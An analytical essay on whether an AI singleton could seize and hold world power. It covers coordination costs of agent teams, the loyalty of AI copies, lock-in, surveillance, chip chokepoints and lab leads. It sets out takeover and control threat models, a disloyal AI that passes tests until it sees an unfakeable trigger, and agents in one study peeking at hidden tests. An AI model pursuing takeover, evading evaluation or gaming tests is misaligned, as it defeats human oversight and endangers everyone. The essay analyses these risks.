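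Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on records of the agents' work. Failure rates differed much less. A single agent failed on 53 percent of the tasks, independent teams on 63 percent and centralized teams on 54 percent. An orchestrator did catch some errors before they reached the final answer, especially when an agent had forgotten a fact established earlier.

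The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

which predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten. For a million agents it would give some 60 billion turns, or 60,000 for each agent, on a task that one agent finishes in seven. Nobody would organize a million agents that way, and a formula fitted to a handful of agents can't predict how a million would behave. It mainly shows that a very large system couldn't just be a bigger version of these small teams.

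Later experiments suggest that agents can limit the overhead of coordination. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), teams of coding agents sent an average of 6.1 messages per run with two agents and 71.3 with eight. The number of possible pairs rose from one to 28, so messages per pair fell from about six to two and a half. Most of the rapid growth in messages came from an opening round in which the agents made contact, and messages became shorter as the teams grew.

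In *Avalon-M1*, the share of working time that teams spent on coordination rose from 12 percent with one specialist to 30 percent with eight. The formula for a hierarchy fits this curve well, unlike the formula for agents who all talk to each other. Teams that coordinated very little or very heavily did worse than average. Large teams did best when they spent 15 to 20 percent of their time on coordination, so the largest ones apparently coordinated too much. Some coordination that looks wasteful is useful because it divides up the work and catches mistakes.

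Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between 1 and 32 agents develop web applications and found that each agent used the least text on average in teams of about eight. This is weak evidence that eight is the best size, because the total amount of text kept growing with every added agent and the measure doesn't account for the quality of the software. Wu and colleagues then put a coordinator between specialized agents. The quality and the amount of text were about the same as with other methods, but the work took longer, as it usually does in a hierarchy.

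The equal budgets in the Google study are a serious limitation when applying it to a world-ruling AI, which would already have many computers and would need to know whether using more of them gets more done. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams under a lead agent did better than agents working alone, though at a much higher cost. An AI with most of the world's computers could afford the extra cost. How to organize thousands or millions of agents for weeks at a time remains an open question.

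All these tasks were short, and nobody was trying to sabotage the teams. The agents got their goal from their instructions and had no time to develop another. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence about wasted effort in small teams, but almost none about whether copies would stay loyal for years. The agents also communicated in text, and Kim and colleagues note that exchanging internal states directly, as in Patel's imagined company, could change how coordination overhead grows.

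One incidental finding in *When Agents Coordinate* does bear on loyalty. When eight agents worked together, they opened files about 39 times per run, but only about 15 of those times in the team's own workspace. Most of the other times, they opened the reference solution, the hidden tests or files from other runs. If a ruler's managers cheated like this, it would receive reports of success from places where nothing had been done, as Soviet planners did from factory managers, even if all its managers were copies of itself.

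### Speed of enforcement

Suppose a world-sized AI loses 90 percent of its effort to coordination. If it has a hundred times the resources of its strongest rival, it can still use ten times as much as that rival has. It would run the economy badly, but this doesn't show that it would fail to stop rivals. Like bad planning, so much waste endangers the AI mainly while it still has serious competitors.

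Delay is more dangerous, because even a ruler with enormous resources must notice a threat, decide what to do and act before the threat becomes too strong. If a report has to pass through twelve steps and each takes an hour, the answer takes half a day. That is fast enough to stop someone from building a chip factory, which takes years, but it would be far too slow against a hostile program that could copy itself onto thousands of servers in ten minutes. Slow coordination would be an objection to domination if threats could grow that quickly.

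A world-sized agent could respond faster by letting local copies act without asking. A copy that guards a data center, for example, could have standing orders to cut its connections at the first sign of an attack. But any copy could misuse this authority, and letting local forces make their own decisions gives them some of the means to rebel. Roman emperors had to trust distant generals with armies, and several of those generals marched on Rome.

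### Rebellion among the copies

A human ruler's subordinates have their own families and ambitions, and outsiders can bribe them. A reader of Dai's post noticed that Bostrom had already considered how an AI might differ. Its parts need not have preferences different from the whole's, so it would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire away or turn into informants. This would also help it keep its plans secret. If Bostrom is right, an AI would be less likely to split than any human government of the same size.

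The copies have to stay loyal as they specialize, however. Dai, drawing on earlier work by the researcher Carl Shulman, compared AI copies with emulations, which are human minds running as software. An organization of emulations could give every job to the person who does it best, but those people would have different values. If it used copies of one loyal person instead, most of the copies would do jobs that someone else could do better. Dai expected AIs to avoid this tradeoff, because each copy could learn a specialty and probably keep its original values. Nobody has yet tested whether copies keep their values over years of separate experience.

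A few disloyal copies would not be much of a threat. Suppose an AI has a million copies, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of rebelling in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one rebels that year is then about 63 percent, but the chance that ten or more rebel is only about one in ten million. The remaining copies could easily deal with the rebels, unless a rebel controlled something like a stock of engineered viruses.

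But copies of the same system are unlikely to fail independently. A shared flaw could change them all in the same way, leaving the AI with a new goal but no internal rival. The AI would split only if a change affected a large group of copies and missed the rest. A faulty update might reach only half of them before somebody stopped it, or the copies on one continent might lose contact for months and keep learning separately. Outsiders could also try to take over one group. Two groups that each held half of the AI's weapons and computers would be rivals, and neither could count on stopping the other.

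The ruler could reduce this risk by regularly replacing all its copies with fresh ones from a single master version. The new copies would lack whatever the old ones had learned locally, which would make them worse at running anything complicated but might not matter much for guarding a data center. Patel's method of merging the copies' experience into a central mind would keep that knowledge but could also transfer any corrupted aims to that mind.

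## A ruler that only needs to stop rivals

An AI that kept replacing its experienced copies with fresh ones would be a poor manager, but it might still be good at stopping rivals, and that may be most of what a ruler has to do. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine whose presence would be "virtually undetectable" in everyday life. It would act as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as security, and might also take on a few other basic tasks of government. People under it would go on farming, trading and electing mayors, and most would notice the machine only if they tried to build something it had forbidden.

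A ruler that only stops rivals largely avoids the objection that no single mind can plan an economy. Hayek's argument applies to whoever decides how to use the world's tin, and this machine would leave that decision to the people who buy and sell tin. Bostrom also warned against assuming that a singleton must have the faults of a large human bureaucracy, such as rigidity and micromanagement. A machine might even encourage variety among its subjects if that served its goals.

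A less restrained ruler might interfere in the economy and do it badly. It could still be secure, because the usual penalties for bad government come from competitors.

### Why bad rulers lose power

Bostrom counts the loss of several protections among the disadvantages of a singleton. If a state today adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it, invade it or intervene in its affairs. Some of its people may leave, and inventions made abroad eventually reach those who stay. More successful countries also give reformers and revolutionaries a model to follow. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* makes the point about emigration, arguing that people harmed by a human world government could not "vote with their feet" against it. Bostrom meant the list as a warning, but it also explains how an incompetent singleton could survive.

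The economist Bryan Caplan makes a similar argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He notes that the Soviet and Chinese communist regimes were most secure when they performed worst. Stalin and Mao starved millions of people and ruled until they died, and conditions were comparatively good by the time their successors began reforms. Caplan concludes that these regimes could have continued as they were, but that the new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice the lives and wealth this required. Khrushchev released most of the slave laborers, Deng returned farming to private hands in all but name, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control.

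In Caplan's view, the successors lost faith mainly because they could see the rest of the world. News of richer and happier countries leaked in, and senior officials were the most likely to travel and see those countries themselves. A regime could cut off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it couldn't borrow foreign ideas. It would fall further behind until its neighbors could remove it at little risk to themselves.

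A world government would not face this dilemma, because its officials would have no better-run country to compare it with and nobody could overtake it. It could let science and the economy stagnate. Caplan thinks stagnation might even make it safer, because officials can follow the rule "Avoid all change" more easily than one against only changes that threaten the regime. He adds that a world divided among a few equally miserable totalitarian states might also be stable, since none would make the others look bad.

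Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries never falls, and rises to 25 percent if it falls to one. He calls these guesses, but the 250-fold difference between the last two shows how much he relies on competition from other countries to limit bad rulers.

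This argument draws on the history of only a few regimes, and many people would instead attribute the Soviet collapse to a badly planned economy that could not keep up in an arms race. Both explanations depend on a richer rival, so neither gives much reason to think that the Soviet system would have ended if it had covered the whole planet.

Caplan accepted that a world ruler could be stable but doubted that AI would produce a world government. Bostrom had suggested in *What is a Singleton?* that a breakthrough in AI might give one agency enough of a lead to form a singleton. Caplan replied that modern communications would make it very hard to keep a monopoly on such a breakthrough for long enough.

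### Decay without competition

Robin Hanson has suggested that a lack of competitors might cause a ruler to fall. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points to many systems that decay with age. Large software systems accumulate dependencies between their parts until every change becomes difficult and somebody writes a replacement from scratch. Legal codes get more tangled, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. Hanson later added a 2023 study which found that premodern states also decayed with time. He asks whether a world government would be more like one of these aging systems or like an industry with many competing firms, which keeps renewing itself.

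Decay has to be severe to endanger a ruler who has no rivals. Hanson's own evidence is that older firms grow more slowly but don't seem to die at a higher rate, even though they have competitors. Replacing the ruler also requires somebody who can take over, and an enforcer exists to prevent that. In another post, *World Government*, Hanson grants that a world government without outside threats "could more easily preserve itself, even if harmful". He expects it to promise too much and to inspire less loyalty than nations do, since nations often unite against foreigners. Weaker loyalty would matter less to an AI whose guards are machines.

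The comparison with software is harder to dismiss, because an AI ruler would be a very large software system. It could rewrite itself from time to time, but each rewrite might change its goals or break its defenses, and no outsider would be there to correct the mistake. Decay is therefore an objection to domination if it eventually disables the enforcers. If decay only makes the ruler slow and unimaginative, Caplan's argument suggests that the ruler could still last a long time. Hanson has since written in *Beware Competent World Govt* that the most worrisome danger he had missed is a world government that works well but has bad values.

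### Enforcement that lasts

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the most detailed case that a ruler could keep its position. They argue that an institution that wanted to stay in power could do so for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, if it had uncontested military and economic dominance and could make any number of AIs that reliably shared its goals.

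Loyal AIs would do every job the institution needed to survive, including generating its electricity and commanding its forces, so its subjects couldn't bring it down by going on strike. They would have to do something actively harmful, and the institution could have far more AIs watching for this than there were people. It would also store copies of everything important all over the world, so only a global catastrophe could destroy it.

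As an extreme case, Finnveden and colleagues imagine assigning one AI to watch each person around the clock. In 2022, eight advanced chips, which together probably did at least as much computation as a human brain, rented for ten dollars an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the world produced. But the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After ten years, the yearly cost would still be more than $100 trillion at the slower rate, but about $2.3 trillion at the faster one. On these figures, total surveillance is unaffordable at first but might become cheap later.

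Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would need to do much less than run the world. It would have to stop others from acquiring weapons strong enough to challenge it and from escaping into space, where they could build up their strength out of its reach. It might also have to suppress a few ideas, if some arguments could change its AIs' goals. They are most uncertain about hacking, because a single attack might do more damage in a centralized world than in a decentralized one.

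Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) objects that no singleton can prevent every threat to its existence, because nothing could survive the end of the universe. Bostrom's definition does have this problem if taken literally. But the end of the universe isn't a rival, and it would come too late to help anyone who wanted to remove the ruler.

A more serious weakness is that the three assumptions already grant most of what a ruler would need, including uncontested dominance and an unlimited supply of loyal agents. Finnveden and colleagues are also less certain that an institution could keep its AIs loyal than that it could store its goals or defeat outsiders. Their work is good evidence that a ruler with such agents could hold its position, but it provides no evidence that anyone will get such agents or such a lead.

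They also concede that a worldwide institution would need "large amounts of internal administration". They answer that China already governs close to a fifth of the world's population, and they see no fundamental barrier to governing the rest. AI might make this easier, because one boss could be in several places at once. But if domination takes a lot of administration, objections to administration may count against domination after all.

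### What a ruler still has to run

Yudkowsky ran into this problem in *Total Nano Domination*, where he conceded that a week's lead in self-copying machines might not be enough. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated that some such machines could spread through the Earth in two days. Their owners would still need fusion weapons, surveillance bacteria or "some other way to actually govern", because machines that cover the planet are of little use to a ruler if they can't recognize a threat or act against it.

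A ruler must first find its rivals. Somebody who modifies an AI in a spare room is as hard to see from the center as Hayek's free lathe, and unlike the lathe's owner, has a reason to hide. Rivals are much easier to find if every dangerous project needs something large and conspicuous, such as a chip plant or a huge data center. An enforcer can also tolerate mistakes that a planner can't. If it closes ten harmless laboratories to stop a dangerous one, its subjects lose some useful inventions, but the ruler is safe. It would still need inspectors, records of the most dangerous equipment, and the power to shut things down, but it wouldn't have to decide what anyone should produce.

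A ruler made of software also has to supply its own machines. It needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and new chips, which currently come from thousands of firms that it could easily damage by governing badly. Yudkowsky guessed that even the Soviet Union could not have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because computing power relies on chip factories. A ruler could reduce this dependence by stockpiling parts, using older and simpler chips, or eventually building factories that reproduce themselves. Until then it could buy what it needs with tax money. If it had to run the industry itself and couldn't do without prices, it could set up markets among its own AIs, as Finnveden and colleagues note. The remaining work is roughly that of a large army's supply service, which is difficult but much smaller than planning an economy.

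### Keeping the enforcers together

Even a ruler that only stops rivals has to run an organization of enforcers. Caplan argued that better surveillance of the public would have done little for totalitarian regimes, which already kept their people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Skeptics inside the party ended those regimes, after hiding their doubts until they reached the top. An AI ruler's copies might likewise develop other goals as they gained experience.

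To check on its guards, the ruler seems to need knowledge that only they have. Suppose a guard shuts down a factory and reports that somebody was building weapons there. The guard may be telling the truth or helping a competing factory, and someone who has never seen the place can't easily tell which. A ruler that wanted to judge every such decision correctly would have the same difficulty as a planner judging a factory manager's excuses.

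Finnveden and colleagues propose that the ruler keep its original goals in one or more stored minds. When a hard question came up, it would start several fresh copies of such a mind, brief them in different ways and compare their answers. Experienced AIs would do the everyday work, and copies that had learned less, and so had less opportunity to change, would supervise them. These supervisors might not know the best action in every case, but they could block catastrophic ones. In the example, a supervisor would only have to make sure that the guard didn't keep the weapons, not decide whether the factory deserved to close.

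Voting could remove random errors. If each of five copies has an independent 1 percent chance of having changed its goals, the chance that at least three have changed is about one in 100,000. Voting doesn't help against a flaw that all five share.

The ruler could also test its guards in simulated crises. But a disloyal AI might behave well until it saw a signal that the testers couldn't fake. For example, it could wait for somebody to show it the factors of a certain very large number, which are easy to check and practically impossible to find. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising an AI closely whenever it receives such an input, or reading its intentions from its internal computations. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually develop AIs transparent enough for their intentions to be read.

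A human ruler can't read officials' memories or restart them from a known state. An AI ruler might do both, so it would have much better information about its own staff than any planner has about an economy. It can often replace guards that only have to recognize a short list of forbidden objects, but replacing guards that judge whether each new invention is dangerous loses knowledge they need for the job. A ruler that only stops rivals still needs a substantial administration, which grows with the number of things it forbids.

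### Rivals that arise from ordinary growth

A region or company could become a rival without plotting to, just by trading well for fifty years and growing rich enough to defy a ruler that had stopped growing. If a ruler starts with ten times the combined strength of everyone else and then stops growing, while their strength grows by 3 percent a year, they catch up in about 78 years. If their strength grows by 30 percent a year, they catch up in less than nine.

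It might seem that the ruler would have to direct the economy to prevent this, but a flat tax could be enough. Suppose it takes a share τ of world output every year and spends it on enforcement. A potential rival produces a share x of world output and spends a fraction m of that on weapons. If weapons wear out at the same rate on both sides, the ratio of the ruler's strength to the rival's will settle at

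eτ/(xm),

where e is how much strength the ruler gets for its money compared with the rival. The economy's growth rate doesn't appear in the formula, because the ruler's income rises along with everyone else's. Take a rival with a tenth of world output that spends half of it on weapons. If the ruler is equally efficient (e = 1), a 10 percent tax makes it twice as strong. It doesn't have to forecast growth or understand where it comes from.

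Inefficiency can change this result. If the ruler gets a tenth as much for its money as the rival does, the same tax leaves it with a fifth of the rival's strength, and it would have to take more than half of world output to stay ahead. A ruler that planned its own weapons industry might well become that inefficient, because it would have no competitors to learn from, while the markets it taxed kept improving. Hayek's argument threatens domination most directly in this case, but only if the ruler lets a rival arm. If inspectors can keep the rival's weapons spending below 1 percent of its output, the inefficient ruler with its 10 percent tax is still ten times as strong.

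Inspectors can enforce such a limit only if they can tell weapons from everything else. A data center used to design medicines might soon be used to plan attacks, and a robot factory might switch to making drones within a week. The ruler would then have to count toward the limit anything that a company could convert to military use before anyone could react. It might also have to keep every company small, for example by breaking up any that reached 1 percent of world output. It would then need to know who owned what and who was secretly working together. Competition authorities already do a modest version of this without planning production.

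The ruler could also hold growth down. Following Caplan's advice to tyrants, to avoid all change, takes no economic skill. Governments have sometimes slowed an industry without meaning to. Hanson cites nuclear power, where strict regulation greatly raised costs and limited construction. But a ruler that froze all technology would also freeze its own, and it could no longer count on discovering a new weapon before someone else did so in secret. Finnveden and colleagues note that the ruler's AIs might not understand what a more capable AI was doing, so the ruler would have to either stay at the forefront of AI or ban any AI more capable than its own.

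The speed of growth could matter more than its size. Yudkowsky imagined a defense chief who learns of a much better battery and has five minutes before a rival builds it into all its weapons. If factories can rebuild themselves that quickly, annual taxes and inspections are useless. The ruler would have to approve new designs before anyone could make them, which is much of what a central planner does. It could refuse nearly every design, which would keep its subjects from becoming dangerous but leave them poor. If it also wanted the benefits of new products, it would need the knowledge that Hayek said no planner could have.

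### Watching a chokepoint

A rough calculation shows how much less an enforcer may need to know than a planner. Suppose a world economy has ten million kinds of product and a hundred thousand places where people make, store or use them. A planner who wants to allocate everything needs at least two numbers for each product in each place, one for how much there is and one for how much people need. That makes

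2 × 10,000,000 × 100,000 = 2 trillion numbers,

and many of them change daily. The planner would also have to know which products can replace which others, and much of this information doesn't exist until somebody has to choose.

An enforcer might only have to watch a chokepoint, an input that every rival depends on. TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States make nearly all of the world's most advanced processors, at roughly a dozen sites and with machines that only ASML makes. If the enforcer allowed for twenty plants and took a thousand measurements at each, it would have 20,000 numbers to follow, a hundred million times fewer than the planner.

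The measurements would also be easier to get. A leading-edge chip plant costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so nobody can build one unnoticed, and it uses so much electricity that an outsider can tell whether it is running. The enforcer doesn't have to know what a chip is worth or which customer needs it most, and it can cut off the power if it has doubts. Hayek's argument applies only weakly here, because little of this knowledge is tacit or scattered.

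The chips the plants have already sold are more of a problem. Suppose there are 50 million advanced AI chips in the world, and the enforcer records where each one is and who uses it. That is 100 million numbers, still 20,000 times fewer than the planner needs. If a dangerous AI requires 100,000 of these chips, at most 500 groups can have enough at any time, and the enforcer can watch all of those groups closely.

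Better algorithms allow an AI to do the same work with less hardware. Suppose a dangerous AI needs 100,000 chips today, and that number falls by a factor of three each year. After ten years two chips would be enough, so 50 million chips could supply 25 million potential rivals. This would happen even if nobody built a new chip plant, so closing every plant on Earth would no longer remove the threat. An enforcer can locate 100,000 chips from the power they use, but to find out whether two chips in someone's office are running a game or a hostile AI, it has to know what is on them. Bostrom expected surveillance and reliable lie detection to help a singleton, and widespread encryption to hinder some kinds of singleton. Encryption would be especially useful to somebody hiding a small system.

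A ruler could try to slow this process by banning research on algorithms. Enforcing the ban would take far more intrusive surveillance than watching factories, because the ruler would have to watch people who think and write. It could also require new chips to report their location or refuse to run certain programs, but that wouldn't affect existing chips.

A small AI would not necessarily be a rival. The ruler's own systems would benefit from the same algorithms and might run on billions of chips. An AI on two chips could be as capable as today's best and still have no chance against them, just as a modern rifle would not help one person defeat a modern army. It would be dangerous if attack were much easier than defense, as it might be with an engineered virus or a hack that spreads by itself. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticizes Bostrom's later hypothesis that some technologies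 may be so devastating that only a state with global reach and extensive surveillance could prevent them. A singleton facing such technologies would have to look into everybody's home and computer, so it could not remain a barely noticeable enforcer.

### Rebuilding the planning objection

A skeptic could use Hayek's premise to argue that knowledge of what people are doing is scattered among billions of them, so no ruler can collect it all, and some rival will grow unnoticed until it is too strong to stop. It's true that no ruler can collect all this knowledge, but the conclusion also requires that a rival can become dangerous using only things too small or too ordinary to attract attention. Whether a rival can do so depends on how much hardware a dangerous AI needs and how much easier it is to attack than to defend, which Hayek's economics can't establish. Today's most capable AI systems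 depend on enormous data centers, so the objection is weak for now. It would become much stronger if a few ordinary computers could run an AI able to do worldwide damage.

Even then, a ruler might have an option that a planner who cares about prosperity lacks. It could make the world simple enough to monitor by confiscating private computers, closing laboratories and moving people away from places that were hard to inspect. States have often done milder versions of this, and have met resistance and evasion. Whether an AI ruler could do it would depend on how many loyal enforcers it had before the cheap and dangerous systems spread. It would also have to keep enough industry running to supply those enforcers.

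## Whether anyone can get and keep a large enough lead

A ruler needs a head start on everyone else to get its enforcers in place before dangerous AI spreads. Hanson doubts that anyone could keep a powerful method secret for long enough, and Drexler expects a hostile AI to meet defenders whose AI is about as good. Both are predictions about the size of the front-runner's lead, and there is now some evidence about that.

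### Present leads

One way to measure a lead is to count the months a rival takes to match the score of another developer's model. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models of any kind by an average of about three months. It also estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Most of the best open models were Chinese by late 2025, so the two averages seem somewhat inconsistent. A difference of a few months may depend on which models and dates the analyst picks.

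Open models had been catching up with closed ones. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 compared them using a popular ranking in which people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The best closed model scored about 8 percent higher than the best open model in January 2024, and less than 2 percent higher in February 2025.

Leads among the largest American companies can also disappear quickly. In the spring of 2026 the best-known models were Anthropic's Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Google's was by far the weakest. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis argued that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, admits to having dismissed DeepMind too, reasoning that OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models and would use them to stay ahead. About six months later, two new Gemini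 models, Carbon and Neon, were doing extremely well on benchmarks. The spring comparison had exaggerated the gap, because Flash is Google's line of smaller and cheaper models, but few people expected Google to catch up so soon.

These comparisons mostly cover models that the public can use, and companies keep some of their models to themselves for months. The true lead is therefore

true lead = public lead + (leader's delay − follower's delay),

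where each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. If the leader is one month ahead in public but holds its models for six months, while the follower holds its own for two, the true lead is five months. Outsiders rarely know either delay.

Internal models can also change estimates of how fast a company is improving. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change of pace. That reading no longer fits once recent internal models are included, and the estimated speedup rises from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary user does. The number is a rough guess, but if it is even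 close to right, two groups with the same model could be very unequal.

Releasing a model makes it easier to copy through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers. *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese news article by 张 about self-improving AI, reports that John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, complained in a podcast that so many open models are distilling Claude that they all write like it. A company can prevent this by keeping its best model private, but it then gives up the revenue from selling it.

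### AI that does AI research

If a company's own models do its research, a small lead might grow by itself. The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they studied test scores of released and unreleased models, computing budgets, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that growth in training compute didn't explain it. They tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

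The doubling is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The 1.4 figure matters for leads because some of Anthropic's speed may have come from catching up with other companies, which doesn't push the frontier forward. Outsiders also can't check the strongest evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what the researchers had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers, so it evidently thinks its competitors could use its methods if they knew them.

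If AI has doubled overall AI progress, it must be speeding up researchers by far more than two times, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, so in Cotra's simple model the rate of discovery grows only with the square root of the researchers' speed. They would have to work nine times as fast to triple it. The easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra guesses that the speedup is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about twelvefold, in informal polls.

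Tadepalli had earlier explained the result with a sevenfold speedup but now finds even that implausible. By the same square-root reasoning, making everyone seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times as many people. Anthropic should then prefer firing 98 percent of its researchers to giving up its best models, and Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree. At OpenAI, the median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep frontier models, which implies a speedup of only about 1.3. But the alternative in OpenAI's question was GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so the full effect of AI should be larger.

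Anthropic may also have given its researchers far more computers for experiments, and METR did not rule this out as a cause. Tadepalli calculates that if the supply of computers grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast, even without any extra help from AI. A competitor with enough money could buy the same advantage.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long a person would need. From March to October, the share rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded at an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models,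 according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, which could shift the success rate considerably. If the agents did only those two kinds of work, in equal numbers, they would succeed 52 percent of the time. If researchers noticed what the agents were good at and made four fifths of the tasks monitoring, the rate would rise to 68 percent without any change in the agents. If researchers instead delegated harder work, the agents would look worse than they are. The figures show that agents do a good deal of OpenAI's research work, but they can't show how much faster the whole company works.

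Research also takes judgment about which experiments are worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this judgment separately. They gave a model an open research problem and let it design experiments, which a fixed coding agent carried out and reported on. The model then drew conclusions and designed the next experiment, and this cycle repeated until it had used 40 hours on an advanced chip or 120 hours had passed. They compared the model with the best attempt by a human expert on each of eight problems, using 24 experts in all. A model that reached the expert's score with half the computing time counted as twice as good.

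The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were so few problems. The efficiency of the best models had been doubling every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. They were reaching good answers much sooner, but the quality of their answers when time ran out still doubled only about every 14.6 months. Reaching good answers sooner would be useful to a company with limited computers, but it is weaker evidence that AI will soon find things the company's competitors can't.

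TasteVal also starts from a problem that somebody else has chosen. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models choose problems by asking them which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the 92 pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. If models still choose projects badly, companies with better human researchers keep an advantage that more AI labor can't replace.

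### Two forecasts

Forecasters disagree about where this leads. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the November forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. It defines this roughly as AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep, even if those researchers were the best in the world. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

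They extended the recent trend in research judgment and got July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the model's parameters. Extending the speedups that staff report gave the middle of 2028. They also ran their own model of AI progress many times with different assumptions. They kept only the runs in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, the figure they derived from METR's estimate, and half of those runs reached a superhuman researcher by February 2027.

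These methods agree partly because they share evidence, and METR's estimate was the largest influence on the forecast. Three months earlier, the chance of a 1.7-times speedup by November was less than 4 percent even in the most aggressive version of the model. The February date therefore depends on an outcome that was unlikely under the model, and shows what would follow if METR's estimate is right. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and said there might be errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

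Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. In the debate Patel hosted, Erdil said the disagreement is mostly about a "software-only singularity", in which the supply of computers and real-world data stays about the same, but better AI uses them so much more efficiently that ten years of progress might happen in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10 to 20 percent chance of this in the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that limitations such as needing too much data would disappear fairly quickly once AI did all the research. Tadepalli has a similar doubt to Erdil's, because METR measured progress toward automating AI research, and skill at that may not carry over to fields where data is hard to collect.

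### Why faster progress may not widen a lead

Both forecasts could come true with five companies tied for first, because how a lead changes depends on which companies get to speed up. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower and each gains one unit of capability a month, so the gap is six units. If both start using the same AI tools on the same day and double their pace, the gap stays at six units, but the lead in time halves because the follower now needs only three months to reach the leader's current level.

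Now suppose each company speeds up only when its own AI is good enough to help. The leader reaches that point first and advances 12 units during the six months the follower needs to reach it. From then on the leader stays 12 units ahead, which is still a six-month lead. If the follower never gets the speedup, the gap grows by one unit a month and reaches 30 units after two years. Only in this last case does the leader's advantage keep growing in months as well as in capability.

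DeepMind's return is evidence against the last case. Tadepalli notes that DeepMind's published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic, so DeepMind seems to have caught up on released models without as large a boost from AI. Anthropic might still be well ahead with its unreleased models. Google has an enormous supply of computers, including chips it designs itself, and a poorer follower might not have caught up.

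Followers can also steal the leader's technology. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company made a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the model itself. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), a podcast interview, Christiano gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He wants the labs to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of its development, and the company developing it could no longer risk slowing down if something went wrong. A thief would still need enough chips to run what it stole. But theft can erase a software lead overnight, which makes it one of the better reasons to doubt that any lead will last. To keep its lead, a leader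 would need much better security than AI companies have now.

### Whether others could stop a leader

A country that has fallen behind in AI might attack the leader's project before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this threat already restrains the great powers. They call the situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state is about to build a superintelligence, its rivals have to fear that it will use the machine against them or lose control of it and endanger everybody, and either outcome would be bad enough to justify sabotage.

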